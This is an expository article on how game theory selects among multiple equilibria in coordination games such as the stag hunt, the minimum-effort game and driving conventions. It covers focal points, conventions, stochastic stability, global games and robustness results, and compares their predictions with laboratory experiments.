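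Kajii and Morris also explain why hare doesn't need this protection. If the usual payoffs are almost certain to apply and the two players' values of p add up to at most 1, common p-belief in those payoffs is also almost certain, whatever the players' information. The sum is 2/3 for hare and 4/3 for stag. In two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, a sum of at most 1 is the same as risk dominance, so a small chance of different payoffs cannot rule out the risk-dominant equilibrium. This guarantee holds only when different payoffs are unlikely from the start. Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz showed that predictions can change if beliefs about beliefs may vary more freely.

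*Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025) studies an investment game with a very large population, in which investing pays s + (the share who invest) − 1 and not investing pays nothing. If s is known to be 0.6, both "everyone invests" and "nobody invests" are equilibria. A player who considers every share equally likely expects a payoff of 0.1 from investing, and so invests. The paper restates for this game an argument by Morris, Shin and Yildiz that derives uniqueness from players' beliefs about one another's beliefs. The restated argument can identify players whose beliefs leave them only one reasonable action, even when others in the same population still have two.

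## Convention and salience: payoffs alone do not select

When two cars meet on a narrow road, the drivers pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Suppose each driver gets 1 if they pass safely and 0 if they crash. The two safe equilibria have equal payoffs, equal deviation losses and equally large basins of attraction, so neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects between them. A population that makes rare mistakes would spend half its time on each side in the long run. Harsanyi and Selten's theory selects the mixed equilibrium, as in the battle of the sexes, so each driver chooses a side at random with equal probability and half of all meetings end in a crash.

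Real drivers avoid this because they know what everyone else in the country does. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people coordinate by using information that isn't in the payoff table, such as the names of the options, what happened last time and what they know of each other's culture. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of convention on this idea in 1969, and Sugden later extended it to property and reciprocity.

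### Focal points

A focal point is an option that players choose because it is salient, meaning that it stands out, and because each expects the other to see that it does. Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they couldn't communicate beforehand, and the most popular answer was Grand Central Station at noon. The station doesn't have to be convenient. Ann should go there if she expects Bob to, and the same is true for Bob, so they can coordinate on a famous landmark even when the payoffs don't determine where to meet.

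Schelling expected focal points to work even when players prefer different equilibria. In the battle of the sexes, the partner who prefers the other event would still rather attend the focal one than spend the evening alone. He thought the need to coordinate would outweigh the players' conflicting preferences, so a player would follow the only available signal even if it favoured the other side.

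### Lewis's conventions

Lewis's account is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his definition. A regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if the following conditions hold and are common knowledge:

1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
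2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. There is an incompatible regularity that everyone would prefer everyone to follow, provided that at least all but one did.

Driving on the right meets all five conditions. Nash equilibrium requires only that no driver gains by switching sides alone, but the fourth condition also requires each driver to want the others to keep right. The fifth makes conventions arbitrary, meaning that a different one would have worked.

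Neither equilibrium of the stag hunt is a convention by this definition. As Aumann pointed out, a hunter who hunts hare still wants the other to hunt stag, so hunting hare fails the fourth condition. Hunting stag then fails the fifth, which requires an alternative convention. The philosopher Seumas Miller used a similar stag hunt to argue that Lewis was wrong to require an alternative, since a custom of hunting stag looks like a convention.

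Sugden dropped Lewis's requirement that people want each other to conform to a convention. Suppose two people want the same item, worth 2. If both yield, they share it and get 1 each. If only one insists, that person gets all of it, and if both insist, they fight and get −1 each. Possession doesn't change these payoffs, but it gives the two players different roles. "Whoever already has the item insists, and the other yields" is an equilibrium, and so is the opposite rule. Under the first rule, the person who yields would be better off if the possessor shared, so the rule isn't a convention in Lewis's sense. Sugden counts it as one because it can resist a small group of people who follow a different rule.

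A shared signal can also coordinate players. Aumann defined a correlated equilibrium as an arrangement in which players act on signals from a common random device and nobody gains by ignoring their own signal. Traffic lights are an example, and the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf think conventions in general work like this. If the couple in the battle of the sexes let a single coin toss decide where they both go, each gets 2 on average. Harsanyi and Selten's solution, in which each partner randomises independently, gives each an average of 3/4.

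Payoffs still affect which convention arises. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argue that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely a solution is to emerge and to last, and Cailin O'Connor proposes a measure based on the likelihood of emergence. By that measure, which side of the road people drive on is highly arbitrary, while hunting hare is much less so in a village that would end up hunting hare from most starting points.

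### Creating a precedent

Lewis's conventions persist because everyone already knows them, but that doesn't explain how two people with no shared history could start one. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out optimal play in a repeated coordination game whose players have identical preferences but are unsure how their partners will respond to the multiple equilibria.

For example, two people might want to meet every day at one of several equally good cafés. They have no common names or agreed order for the cafés, but each learns afterwards where the other went. With two cafés, they meet on the first day with probability 1/2. If they miss each other, each can return to the same café or switch. They can't agree on who should switch, so they can do no better than each toss a coin. On average they first meet on day two. After that, both return to the café where they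 met, because it is the only one where they have met before.

With three cafés, the chance of meeting on the first day falls to 1/3. But if the players miss each other, exactly one café remains that neither has visited, and both can go there the next day. They therefore meet by the second day, after 1⅔ days on average. Adding an equally good option speeds up coordination because it makes the players' shared history more informative.

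Crawford and Haller also give examples in which players sometimes choose a dominated action early on to try to create a useful precedent. Suppose there are ten cafés and either person can stay at home, which never leads to a meeting. If Ann goes out while Bob stays at home, her café is the only one either has visited, and both go there the next day. If both go out and miss each other, nothing favors one of the two visited cafés over the other. A pair who always go out miss 1.8 meetings on average. If each instead stays at home with probability 1/3 until at least one of them has gone out, the average falls to about 1.5.

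A precedent helps only if both players see today's problem as the same as yesterday's. If Ann and Bob first met at an Italian café beside a station, it isn't obvious whether they should look for an Italian café or a station in the next town. The lecture notes *Behavioral Economics* describe labels as the language players use to recognise such analogies and record their experience.

### Choosing among descriptions

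Bacharach's variable frame theory starts from how players describe their options. A player's frame is the set of attributes the player thinks about. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) explain in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* that perception and other nonrational characteristics determine the frame, and that players then act rationally within it.

Suppose two players each pick one of ten blocks, two red and eight blue, and win a prize if they pick the same one. Players who don't distinguish the blocks by colour have to pick at random from all ten, and they match one time in ten. Players who notice colour can both pick at random from the red blocks and match half the time, or from the blue blocks and match one time in eight.

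Now suppose one of the blue blocks has a wavy grain, which each player notices with probability v. If everyone who notices the grain picks that block, a player who has noticed it wins with probability v, the chance that the partner noticed it too. If they all ignore the grain and pick red, the chance of winning is 1/2. The wavy block is the better choice only if v is above 1/2. A good focal point has to be easy to notice and have a description that fits few options.

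Frames change the selection problem by changing the game. A game with ten equally good equilibria becomes something like Hi-Lo, where one way of choosing is better for both players than the others. The theory still has to assume that players will choose the better one, so it has the same circularity that Colman found in Hi-Lo. But because payoff dominance and risk dominance agree in Hi-Lo, this assumption is much weaker than the one needed to select stag in the stag hunt.

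Bacharach and Bernasconi report an experiment that confirmed most of the theory's claims, but the theory doesn't explain where the frames come from. Daskalova and Vriend (2021) suggest in *Learning frames* that people learn them by reinforcement, using a way of categorising their options more often when it has worked well. Their model reproduced the main patterns in existing data from coordination games and suggests a trade-off between coarse and fine categories when players have to learn.

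### Labels in the laboratory

The classic experiments use games where only the labels distinguish the equilibria. In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Mehta, Starmer and Sugden compared people who answered questions however they liked with people who earned money for giving the same answer as a partner. The comparison shows whether people coordinate only because the same things come to mind. Asked to name a year, someone answering freely might choose their birth year, while someone trying to match a stranger might choose the current year. People who were trying to match gave the same answer more often than they would have if they had answered freely. A companion paper, *Focal Points in Pure Coordination Games* (Mehta, 1994), tested the same hypothesis, that players use shared ideas of salience to find focal points.

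Researchers usually measure success by the chance that two randomly chosen participants would match. If 70 percent write "rose" and 30 percent write "tulip", that chance is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58 percent.

Experiments have given much less support to Schelling's claim that focal points survive a conflict of interest. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that salient labels often produced coordination when payoffs were equal, but lost much of their effect when payoffs differed even slightly. In one set of games, two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing unless they matched. *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs* (van Elten and Penczynski, 2019) repeated these games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg. The table compares the matching rates with those of the mixed equilibrium.

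| Payoffs at X | Payoffs at Y | Crawford and colleagues | Van Elten and Penczynski | Mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 64% | 93% | 50% |
| 5, 5.1 | 5.1, 5 | 38% | 49% | 50% |
| 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 46% | 49% | 50% |
| 5, 10 | 10, 5 | 47% | 50% | 44% |

In the second game of the rerun, the difference between 5 and 5.1, worth 4 euro cents, cut the matching rate from 93 to 49 percent. Players would have done about as well by tossing coins, and in the original experiment they did worse than that. *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games* reports that higher stakes increased coordination on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal.

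Crawford and colleagues explain the collapse with a level-k model, in which players reason a limited number of steps about each other. In the second game, player 1 earns more at Y and player 2 earns more at X. A level-0 player chooses the option where they earn more. A level-1 player expects this and chooses the other player's preferred option, so two level-1 players fail to match. A level-2 player expects the other to give in and chooses their own preferred option, so two level-2 players also fail to match. Players match only if one has an odd level and the other an even one. If a share s of the players in each role has an odd level, the matching rate is 2s(1 − s), which can't exceed one half. A split of about three quarters to one quarter gives the 38 percent in the original experiment.

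The rerun also collected evidence on how students reasoned. They worked in teams of two, and each sent their teammate a proposed choice and a message justifying it. Three assistants then classified the messages. Among messages that might have involved reasoning about the other team, 49 of 56 started from a label when payoffs were equal, compared with 23 of 275 in the three unequal X–Y games. In most of those 275, the writer instead assumed that less thoughtful players would choose their own higher payoff. One student proposed the option that paid their own team less, and added, "I hope they don't think as laterally as we do".

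When payoffs were equal, players in many messages looked for a rule that would work if both teams followed it. Van Elten and Penczynski classify this as team reasoning, but they found only two messages that might show the shift to asking "what should we do?" that Bacharach described. Looking for a common rule may not require people to think of themselves as a team.

Neither kind of reasoning accounts for all the results. In another game from the original experiment, players chose among three slices of a pie. Two paid 6 to each player, and the third, which differed in colour and position, paid 5. A pair who can't tell the first two apart would get 3 on average by choosing between them at random, so both should take the third. Yet the matching rate was only 35 percent. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, found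 that people are less likely to reason collectively when the best equilibrium for the pair, like the third slice, pays everyone less than the alternatives would if players could coordinate on them. They are more likely to reason collectively when the best equilibrium gives more equal payoffs than the alternatives.

### Prediction or hindsight?

A focal point is easy to explain after people have chosen it. If Schelling's respondents had chosen the Empire State Building, its height would have seemed as good an explanation as Grand Central's fame. An account that can explain any choice this way predicts nothing, and even experimenters often struggle to predict what participants will notice.

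Researchers can measure salience before the game starts. They can ask one group which option stands out, or what its members would choose if they had no reason to match, and use the answers to predict what a second group will do when it has to coordinate. Variable frame theory also predicts how choices should change with the number of options that fit a description and the share of people who notice that description.

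These measurements may not carry over to even slightly different conditions, though. When all three slices of the pie paid 5 to each player, 94 percent of participants in the original experiment chose the slice that stood out, and the matching rate was 89 percent. In the rerun, the slices also carried the symbols $, # and §. Only 55 percent chose that slice, 37 percent chose the one marked $, and the matching rate fell to 44 percent. Van Elten and Penczynski doubt that the dollar sign mattered much, since only about a dozen students mentioned its meaning.

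Results like this make Harsanyi and Selten's decision to ignore context easier to understand. Their theory also does surprisingly well in the unequal X–Y games. These are versions of the battle of the sexes, so the theory selects the mixed equilibrium, which comes close to most of the matching rates but fits the players' choices less well. In that equilibrium, the probability of choosing one's own favourite rises from just over 50 percent in the second game to 67 percent in the fourth, but in the rerun the observed share stayed between 53 and 61 percent.

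Rational strangers with no context at all are hard to find, even in a laboratory. This weakens a possible defence of the theory, that where payoffs are equal it is about such strangers. An experimenter has to name the options and present them in some order, and one student in the rerun proposed X "because it is in first place". Crawford and Haller's players start with almost no context, but by the second day they have a history to use.

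## Do the theories agree, and how much depends on the kind of noise assumed

Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, rare uniform mistakes and slightly noisy private signals all lead to hare in the two-hunter stag hunt. In any symmetric two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, all three select the risk-dominant one. Their agreement looks like strong support for risk dominance because they make such different assumptions about the players.

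Some of the agreement is by design. Van Damme and Carlsson quote Harsanyi and Selten as saying that they designed risk dominance to reproduce Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, which maximises the product of the players' gains. The theories also have few ways to differ in two-by-two games. A hunter with one partner is unsure only about the probability that the partner hunts stag, so any theory that treats the two actions alike ends up comparing the 2/3 threshold with one half. A hunter with two partners also needs a view on how the partners' choices are related.

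### Three hunters

Suppose three hunters get 1 each if all of them hunt stag, and a stag hunter gets 0 otherwise. Hare always pays x, which is between 0 and 1. "All hunt stag" and "all hunt hare" are both strict equilibria, and a hunter should choose stag if the probability that both of the others will do so is above x. Van Damme and Carlsson compared four theories in games of this kind. The theories imply different values for that probability:

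- **Product of deviation losses.** Each hunter loses 1 − x by leaving stag alone and x by leaving hare alone, so stag has the larger product if x is below 1/2. Werner Güth justified this rule by supposing that each hunter treats the other two as a single person, who is equally likely to choose either action.
- **Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance.** Each hunter starts by believing that the others hunt stag independently, each with probability 1 − x. Both do so with probability (1 − x)², which is above x if x is below about 0.382. Tracing changes nothing here, because all three start with the same plan.
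- **Global games.** A hunter at the cutoff thinks that zero, one or two of the others are equally likely to hunt stag. The probability of two is 1/3.
- **Resistance dominance.** Güth and Kalkofen's rule compares how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. In this game, it selects stag if a hunter would choose it when each of the others tosses a coin, so the probability is 1/4.

Uniform mistakes don't involve such a belief. Suppose the same three people hunt together every day, and each responds to what the other two did last time. One mistake is enough to end stag hunting, but a move from hare to stag takes at least two, because the others keep hunting hare after a single mistake. Hare is therefore stochastically stable for every x, even 0.01, when a stag is worth a hundred times as much as a hare.

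With x = 0.36, the verdicts are split:

| Theory | Probability that both others hunt stag | Selects stag if x is below | Choice at x = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | not used | 1 | Stag |
| Product of deviation losses | 0.50 | 0.50 | Stag |
| Harsanyi–Selten risk dominance | 0.41 | 0.382 | Stag |
| Global games | 0.33 | 0.333 | Hare |
| Resistance dominance | 0.25 | 0.25 | Hare |
| Uniform mistakes, fixed group | not used | never | Hare |

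Van Damme and Carlsson attribute the differences to how closely players expect the others' beliefs or choices to be correlated. If each of the two other players has a 1/2 chance of hunting stag, the chance that both do is 1/2 when they always make the same choice, but only 1/4 when they choose independently. Global games lie between these cases because the others' estimates are all based on the same forest.

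The gaps between the thresholds widen as the group grows. With ten hunters, all of whom are needed to catch the stag, the four thresholds in the middle of the table become 0.5, about 0.18, 0.1 and about 0.002. The product-of-losses criterion does not depend on group size, which Güth admitted might be a major deficiency.

Which of these theories is most cautious depends on the game. Suppose any two of the three hunters can catch the stag, and only those who hunt it get 1. The thresholds are then 1/2 for the product of losses, about 0.62 for Harsanyi and Selten, 2/3 for global games and 3/4 for resistance dominance, the reverse of the previous order. Uniform mistakes now select stag for every x.

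### Mistakes that depend on their cost

The evolutionary approach can agree with global games if mistakes are less likely when they lose a player more payoff. The reason involves the game's potential, a single function that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action.

Set the potential of the three-hunter game to 0 when everyone hunts hare. The first hunter to switch to stag loses x, and so does the second, but the third gains 1 − x. The potential is therefore

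- 0 with no stag hunters
- −x with one
- −2x with two
- 1 − 3x with three.

Each equilibrium is a peak of the potential, because the potential falls if any one hunter switches. "All hunt stag" is the higher peak if x is below 1/3, and van Damme notes that this is also the condition for stag in a global game. The conditions match because a hunter at the cutoff in the global game considers zero, one or two companions equally likely, and so averages the same three payoff changes that the potential adds up. In the original two-player game, the potential is 0 when both hunt hare, −2 when only one hunts stag and −1 when both do, so hare is the higher peak.

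*How Noise Matters* (Blume, 1994) compares uniform mistakes with a logit rule, under which the odds of choosing stag over hare are e^(β × payoff advantage of stag), where β measures how precisely people respond to payoffs. As β grows, all mistakes become rare, and a mistake that loses twice as much payoff becomes roughly as unlikely as two of the smaller mistakes both happening.

We now add up the payoff lost through each mistake instead of counting mistakes. If the three hunters reconsider one at a time, leaving stag takes one mistake that loses 1 − x, and leaving hare takes two that lose x each. At x = 0.36, the total loss is 0.64 for leaving stag and 0.72 for leaving hare, so hare is harder to leave. At x = 0.3, the totals are 0.7 and 0.6, so stag is harder to leave. The switch comes where 1 − x = 2x, which is again at x = 1/3.

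More precisely, the long-run probability of each combination of actions is proportional to e^(β × potential). With x = 0.36 and β = 50, the group is about 55 times as likely to be all hunting hare as all hunting stag. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) uses the same formula for stag hunts between neighbours on a network. The network doesn't affect which equilibrium the agents reach in the long run when β is very large, but when β is limited, agents with more connections are more likely to end up all doing the same thing.

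The logit threshold of 1/3 also holds in a large population whose members meet in random threes, but the prediction under uniform mistakes changes from "never stag" to "stag when x is below 1/4". If a share p of the population hunts stag, a hunter's two partners both do so with probability p², so stag is the best response when p is above √x. Uniform mistakes favour the equilibrium with the larger basin of attraction, which is stag when √x is below 1/2, or x below 1/4.

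Blume also proved that in symmetric two-by-two games with a large enough population, noise always selects the risk-dominant equilibrium if the chance of a mistake depends only on the payoff lost by making it, and not on which action is the mistake. Uniform and logit mistakes both meet this condition, so they select the same equilibrium. Blume showed that any noise of the same general form that violates the condition selects the risk-dominated equilibrium in at least one coordination game.

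### Noise that reverses the prediction

There is good reason to doubt that mistakes are equally likely in every equilibrium. If mistakes are experiments, people should experiment less when they are doing well. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, point out that players who earn the game's highest payoff have no reason to try anything else, while those stuck in the worse equilibrium might experiment in the hope of reaching the better one.

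In the village of ten hunters, four mistakes end stag hunting and seven end hare hunting. Suppose hunters make mistakes 10 percent of the time when the village hunts hare, but only 1 percent when it hunts stag. The village then takes about 110,000 rounds on average to leave hare and 500,000 to leave stag, so it spends roughly four fifths of its time hunting stag. If the error rate is ε in the hare village and ε² in the stag village, the probability of leaving stag is of order ε⁸ and the probability of leaving hare is of order ε⁷, so stag is the stochastically stable state.

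Bergin and Lipman's theorem is much more general. If mistake rates can vary with the state of the population in any way, suitable small rates can bring the long-run outcome as close as one likes to any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes. These outcomes include every strict equilibrium and any division of time between them. Adding rare mistakes therefore rules out none of them unless the analyst restricts how the mistake rates vary.

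The theorem depends on some mistakes becoming rare faster than others. If stag hunters always made a tenth as many mistakes as hare hunters, however rare mistakes became, hare would be selected in the limit, because it takes four mistakes to leave the stag equilibrium and seven to leave the hare equilibrium.

Bergin and Lipman mention another plausible principle, that mistakes with larger losses should become rare more quickly. In the stag hunt, this conflicts with the idea that satisfied people experiment less. A hunter loses 1 by deserting stag and 2 by deserting hare, so the larger loss makes hare harder to leave, whereas contentment makes stag harder. Both are reasonable accounts of human error, and they can select opposite equilibria.

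Even when the mistakes stay the same, the outcome can depend on how people are matched and how they adjust. *Efficient equilibrium selection in evolutionary games with random matching* (Robson and Vega-Redondo, 1996) models people who meet at random and adjust according to each action's average realized payoff. As mistakes become rare, this process selects the payoff-dominant equilibrium in symmetric two-by-two coordination games.

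For example, suppose everyone in a village of 100 hunts hare, except two people who hunt stag by mistake. If those two happen to be paired, stag hunters average 4 and hare hunters average 2, so the whole village may switch to stag. The chance of that pairing is 1 in 99, and it doesn't shrink as mistakes become rarer. Switching from stag to hare takes many more mistakes, even with lucky pairings. If every mistaken hare hunter meets a stag hunter and gets 3, it still takes 21 of them to bring the average for stag below 3. In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, each hunter's payoff is an average over everyone they could meet, so the two mistaken stag hunters would get about 0.04 and go back to hare.

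### Noise in what players know

Global games are less sensitive to the details of noise in some respects. The three-hunter threshold of 1/3 holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the hunters' errors are independent and identically distributed and all values of x are equally likely beforehand. In *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extended the uniqueness result to a broad class of games with strategic complements and any number of players and actions. But they also found that which outcome survives may depend on fine details of the noise, even as the noise vanishes, and they gave conditions on the payoffs that rule this out.

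An analyst using global games has to place the original game in a larger family of games with different payoffs, as when x varies with the number of hares. Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann proved in *Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that the selected outcome doesn't depend on which payoff functions the analyst uses to do this. They also showed how to check whether the shape of the noise matters in a game with many actions, by splitting the game into smaller ones.

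The prediction depends heavily on whether players are unsure about a common payoff or about each other's separate payoffs. Van Damme and Carlsson describe hunters who each have an independent probability ε of finding an exceptional hare, worth more than a share of the stag. If the other two hunt stag unless they find one, both turn up with probability (1 − ε)², so hunting stag is worthwhile for a hunter with an ordinary hare as long as (1 − ε)² is at least x. At x = 0.36, the stag equilibrium survives even if each hunter has a 40 percent chance of finding an exceptional hare. If the hunters are instead unsure about a value of x that is the same for everyone, an arbitrarily small amount of noise eliminates the stag equilibrium.

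Kajii and Morris ask which equilibria survive every kind of noise. They call an equilibrium robust if behaviour close to it remains an equilibrium in every game where the players almost always have the original payoffs, whatever they believe about each other. Some strict equilibria fail this test, and many games have no robust equilibrium, including some whose only Nash equilibrium is strict.

An equilibrium can pass by having values of p that add up to less than 1 across the players, where each player's p is how sure that player must be of the others. In the three-hunter game, the sum is 3x for stag and 3(1 − x) for hare, so stag passes if x is below 1/3 and hare passes if x is above 2/3. At x = 0.36, the sums are 1.08 and 1.92, so we can't tell from this condition whether either one passes.

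The test also rules out fewer equilibria if the analyst restricts the disturbances. Every strict equilibrium survives if the players almost always have something close to common knowledge of the payoffs, or if each player's chance of having unusual payoffs is independent of whether the others have them.

Weinstein and Yildiz reach the most sceptical conclusion in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. They proved that an arbitrarily small change in a player's beliefs can make any rationalizable action the only rationalizable one. An action is rationalizable if it survives iterated dominance, as both actions in the stag hunt do.

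In their example, two players each choose whether to attack. Each gets 0.4 if both attack, a lone attacker gets −0.6, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. Attacking is worthwhile only if the other player attacks with probability at least 0.6, so "neither attacks" is risk-dominant. Suppose the players initially assign probability 1/2 to these payoffs and 1/2 to payoffs that make attacking dominant. Player 1 then learns which payoffs are the true ones. If they are the ones above, she sends a message and automatic confirmations follow, as in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, except that each message is lost with probability 1/2.

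If player 2 receives nothing, he thinks there is a 2/3 chance that the payoffs are the unusual ones, so he attacks. By induction, players also attack after any number of messages, as they hunted hare in the mail game, because a player whose last message goes unanswered thinks there is a 2/3 chance that it was lost. Both therefore always attack. If the unusual payoffs make *not* attacking dominant instead, neither ever attacks, by the same reasoning.

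After 50 messages, the players in both versions know the payoffs, know that the other knows them, and so on for about 50 levels. An observer who could check only those levels couldn't tell the versions apart, yet the only reasonable action is different in each. Weinstein and Yildiz also proved that, in a precise mathematical sense, situations with a single rationalizable action are typical and those with several are borderline cases. This supports the claim in global games that multiplicity comes from idealised assumptions about knowledge. The result doesn't help with prediction, because the observer can't know which side of a borderline case the players are on.

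This doesn't contradict Kajii and Morris's guarantee for risk-dominant equilibria, because that guarantee applies only when unusual payoffs are unlikely from the start, and in the example they weren't. Their notion of closeness suits players who started from a shared view and then received information. Weinstein and Yildiz have in mind players who already hold their beliefs when the game begins, and they treat the stage before that as only a modelling device.

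### Taking the noise from the setting

A natural reply to these results is that analysts should choose the noise to fit the situation they are modelling. Bergin and Lipman conclude that economists need a model of what mistakes are and why people make them. Van Damme and Carlsson similarly think that only the context can show whether to assume shared or independent uncertainty about payoffs. The hunters' uncertainty about how many hares the forest holds this year is shared, while their uncertainty about whether each will find an unusually fat one is independent. Real hunters face both kinds, so the analyst also has to judge which matters more.

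This reply is strong when the noise is observable. An engineer who programs agents with the logit rule knows exactly what mistakes they make. In a human population, researchers could measure whether people err less when mistakes would lower their payoffs more, or when they are content. Bergin and Lipman's reversal also requires quite a large difference in mistake rates in a big village. If hare hunters make mistakes 5 percent of the time, stag hunters must make them less than about 0.25 percent of the time for stag to last longer.

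The reply works less well against Weinstein and Yildiz, since no finite set of facts about the players' beliefs is enough to rule out the changes they describe. Penta (2013) objects that their theorem assumes the players have no common knowledge about payoffs, which is an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings. Someone who knows that certain payoffs are impossible, and that the players all know this too, may be able to rule out more, but this again requires knowledge of the particular situation.

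Accepting the reply also means giving up Harsanyi and Selten's aim of deriving the solution from the game's mathematical structure alone. Two villages with identical payoffs could settle on different equilibria because one pairs its hunters at random each day and the other doesn't, or because people in one village experiment more when times are bad. To predict which equilibrium a village will settle on, an analyst has to know how its people meet and how they make mistakes.

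## What people do in coordination experiments

In a laboratory, an experimenter sets the payoffs, decides who plays with whom and records every choice. When one equilibrium is best for everyone, people often start by aiming for it and then move towards safer choices. How far they move depends on the size of the group, how much a mistake lowers their payoff and whether they expect to play with the same people again.

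### Starting high and ending low

In the main experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, groups of 14 to 16 people played the minimum-effort game for ten rounds and learned only their group's lowest choice after each round. *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford, 1997) reports that 31 percent of first choices were at level 7 and only 2 percent at level 1. By the last round, more than three quarters of the players chose level 1.

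Devetag and Ortmann's *When and Why?* describes sessions in which the experimenters made effort free partway through, and 96 percent of choices rose to level 7. When effort became costly again, the groups fell back to the lowest level despite that success. Pairs did much better. Two people who stayed together reached the best equilibrium, but when partners changed every round, effort showed little or no trend.

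Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria describes the large groups' behavior throughout. Payoff dominance selects level 7, which almost a third of people chose at first but very few chose at the end. Most had moved by then to level 1, the choice selected by risk dominance, which almost nobody made at first. In this game, then, the tracing procedure is a better description of learning than of what people think before they act. Crawford also compared the full theory, which applies payoff dominance first, with opening choices in five versions of the effort games. It matched between 15 and 52 percent of those choices, compared with the 14 percent expected from guessing among seven levels.

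### Changing the cost of effort

Goeree and Holt (2005), in *An experimental study of costly coordination*, varied the cost of effort, c, without changing the set of pure-strategy equilibria. In each session, ten students played ten rounds in random pairs. Each chose an effort between 110 and 170 and earned, in cents, the lower of the pair's two efforts minus c times their own. For any c between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose the same effort, and both earn the most when they choose 170. Three sessions used c = 1/4 and three used c = 3/4.

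First choices averaged near the middle of the range at both costs, with no statistically significant difference between them. By the fifth round, choices at the two costs clearly differed. In the last three rounds, average effort was 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost.

The potential of the game predicts this difference. It equals the lowest effort minus c times the sum of everyone's efforts. If all n players raise their effort by one unit, the potential changes by 1 − nc, so it is highest when everyone chooses the maximum effort if nc is below 1, and when everyone chooses the minimum effort if nc is above 1. In the game of van Huyck and colleagues, raising effort by one level costs a player half of what the player gains when the group's lowest effort rises by one level, so c is 1/2. The next table compares this prediction with the results in large groups and in groups that changed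 partners each round.

| Group | c | nc | Highest potential | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 people | 1/2 | 7 to 8 | Lowest effort | Fell to the bottom |
| 14 to 16 people | 0 | 0 | Highest effort | Rose to the top |
| Random pairs | 1/2 | 1 | Tie | No clear trend |
| Random pairs | 1/4 | 0.5 | Highest effort | Rose to 159 out of 170 |
| Random pairs | 3/4 | 1.5 | Lowest effort | Fell to 126 |
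| Random threes | 1/10 | 0.3 | Highest effort | Rose to the top |
| Random threes | 1/2 | 1.5 | Lowest effort | Fell |

The predicted direction is right every time, although the second row is an easy case because nobody can lose by choosing the top level when effort is free. The predicted endpoint is often wrong. The pairs didn't reach either end of the range, and two extra sessions of 20 rounds showed no sign that more time would have changed this.

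Goeree and Holt explain the gap with the logit rule. They estimated the noise from the pairs' choices and found that a choice that pays 7.4 cents less than another is only about 37 percent as likely. The fitted model gives average efforts of 154 and 126, close to the observed 159 and 126. For the groups of three, it predicted an average of 129 at the higher cost, which was close to where they ended up. At the lower cost it predicted 154, but that group settled at 170.

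This is good evidence that the cost of mistakes matters, but it doesn't entirely rule out uniform mistakes, which are equally likely whatever they cost. Someone who responds only to their last partner should copy that partner's effort whether c is 1/4 or 3/4, so uniform mistakes would produce no difference between the two cases. Someone who responds to the whole group raises their effort as long as the chance that a partner chose more is above c. They would stop when a quarter of the others chose more if c is 1/4, and when three quarters did if c is 3/4. Effort would then drift up in the first case and down in the second, even with uniform mistakes.

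### When the first round decides

*Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) reports a second experiment, in which pay depended on the group's median choice instead of its lowest. Nine people each chose a level from 1 to 7. In the main version, everyone earned more when the median was higher, and each player lost 5 cents times the square of the distance between their choice and the median.

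In all twelve sessions, across three versions of the payoffs, the median choice was the same in the last round as in the first. None of the six groups that played the main version reached the best equilibrium. The payoffs can explain why a group would stay at a worse one. If the other eight players choose 5, a player who chooses 7 leaves the median at 5 and earns 20 cents less than by choosing 5.

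This is the clearest laboratory case of history selecting an equilibrium. Groups with identical payoffs settled at different levels, which no theory that assigns a single outcome to each payoff table can predict. Stochastic stability concerns a much longer run, so ten rounds hardly test it.

The steep penalty for missing the median probably contributed to the result. Goeree and Holt ran a median game with groups of three, an ordinary cost of effort, c, and no such penalty. From similar starting points, average effort rose to 157 when c was 0.1, changed little when c was 0.4, and fell to 113 when c was 0.6. Devetag and Ortmann raise the same problem with comparisons between the two classic experiments, which differ in their penalties as well as in whether the lowest or the median choice counts.

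### Stag hunts

In 1992 Russell Cooper and colleagues ran the first laboratory stag hunt, with payoffs that strongly favored hare. Players earned 1,000 points each if both chose stag, but a player who chose stag alone earned nothing. Choosing hare earned 800 points whatever the other player did, so stag was worthwhile only if the other player would choose it at least 80 percent of the time. In the sessions without messages, the share of stag choices fell from 57 percent at the start to 3 percent after 22 rounds (Silva 2024, *Coordination in stag hunt games*).

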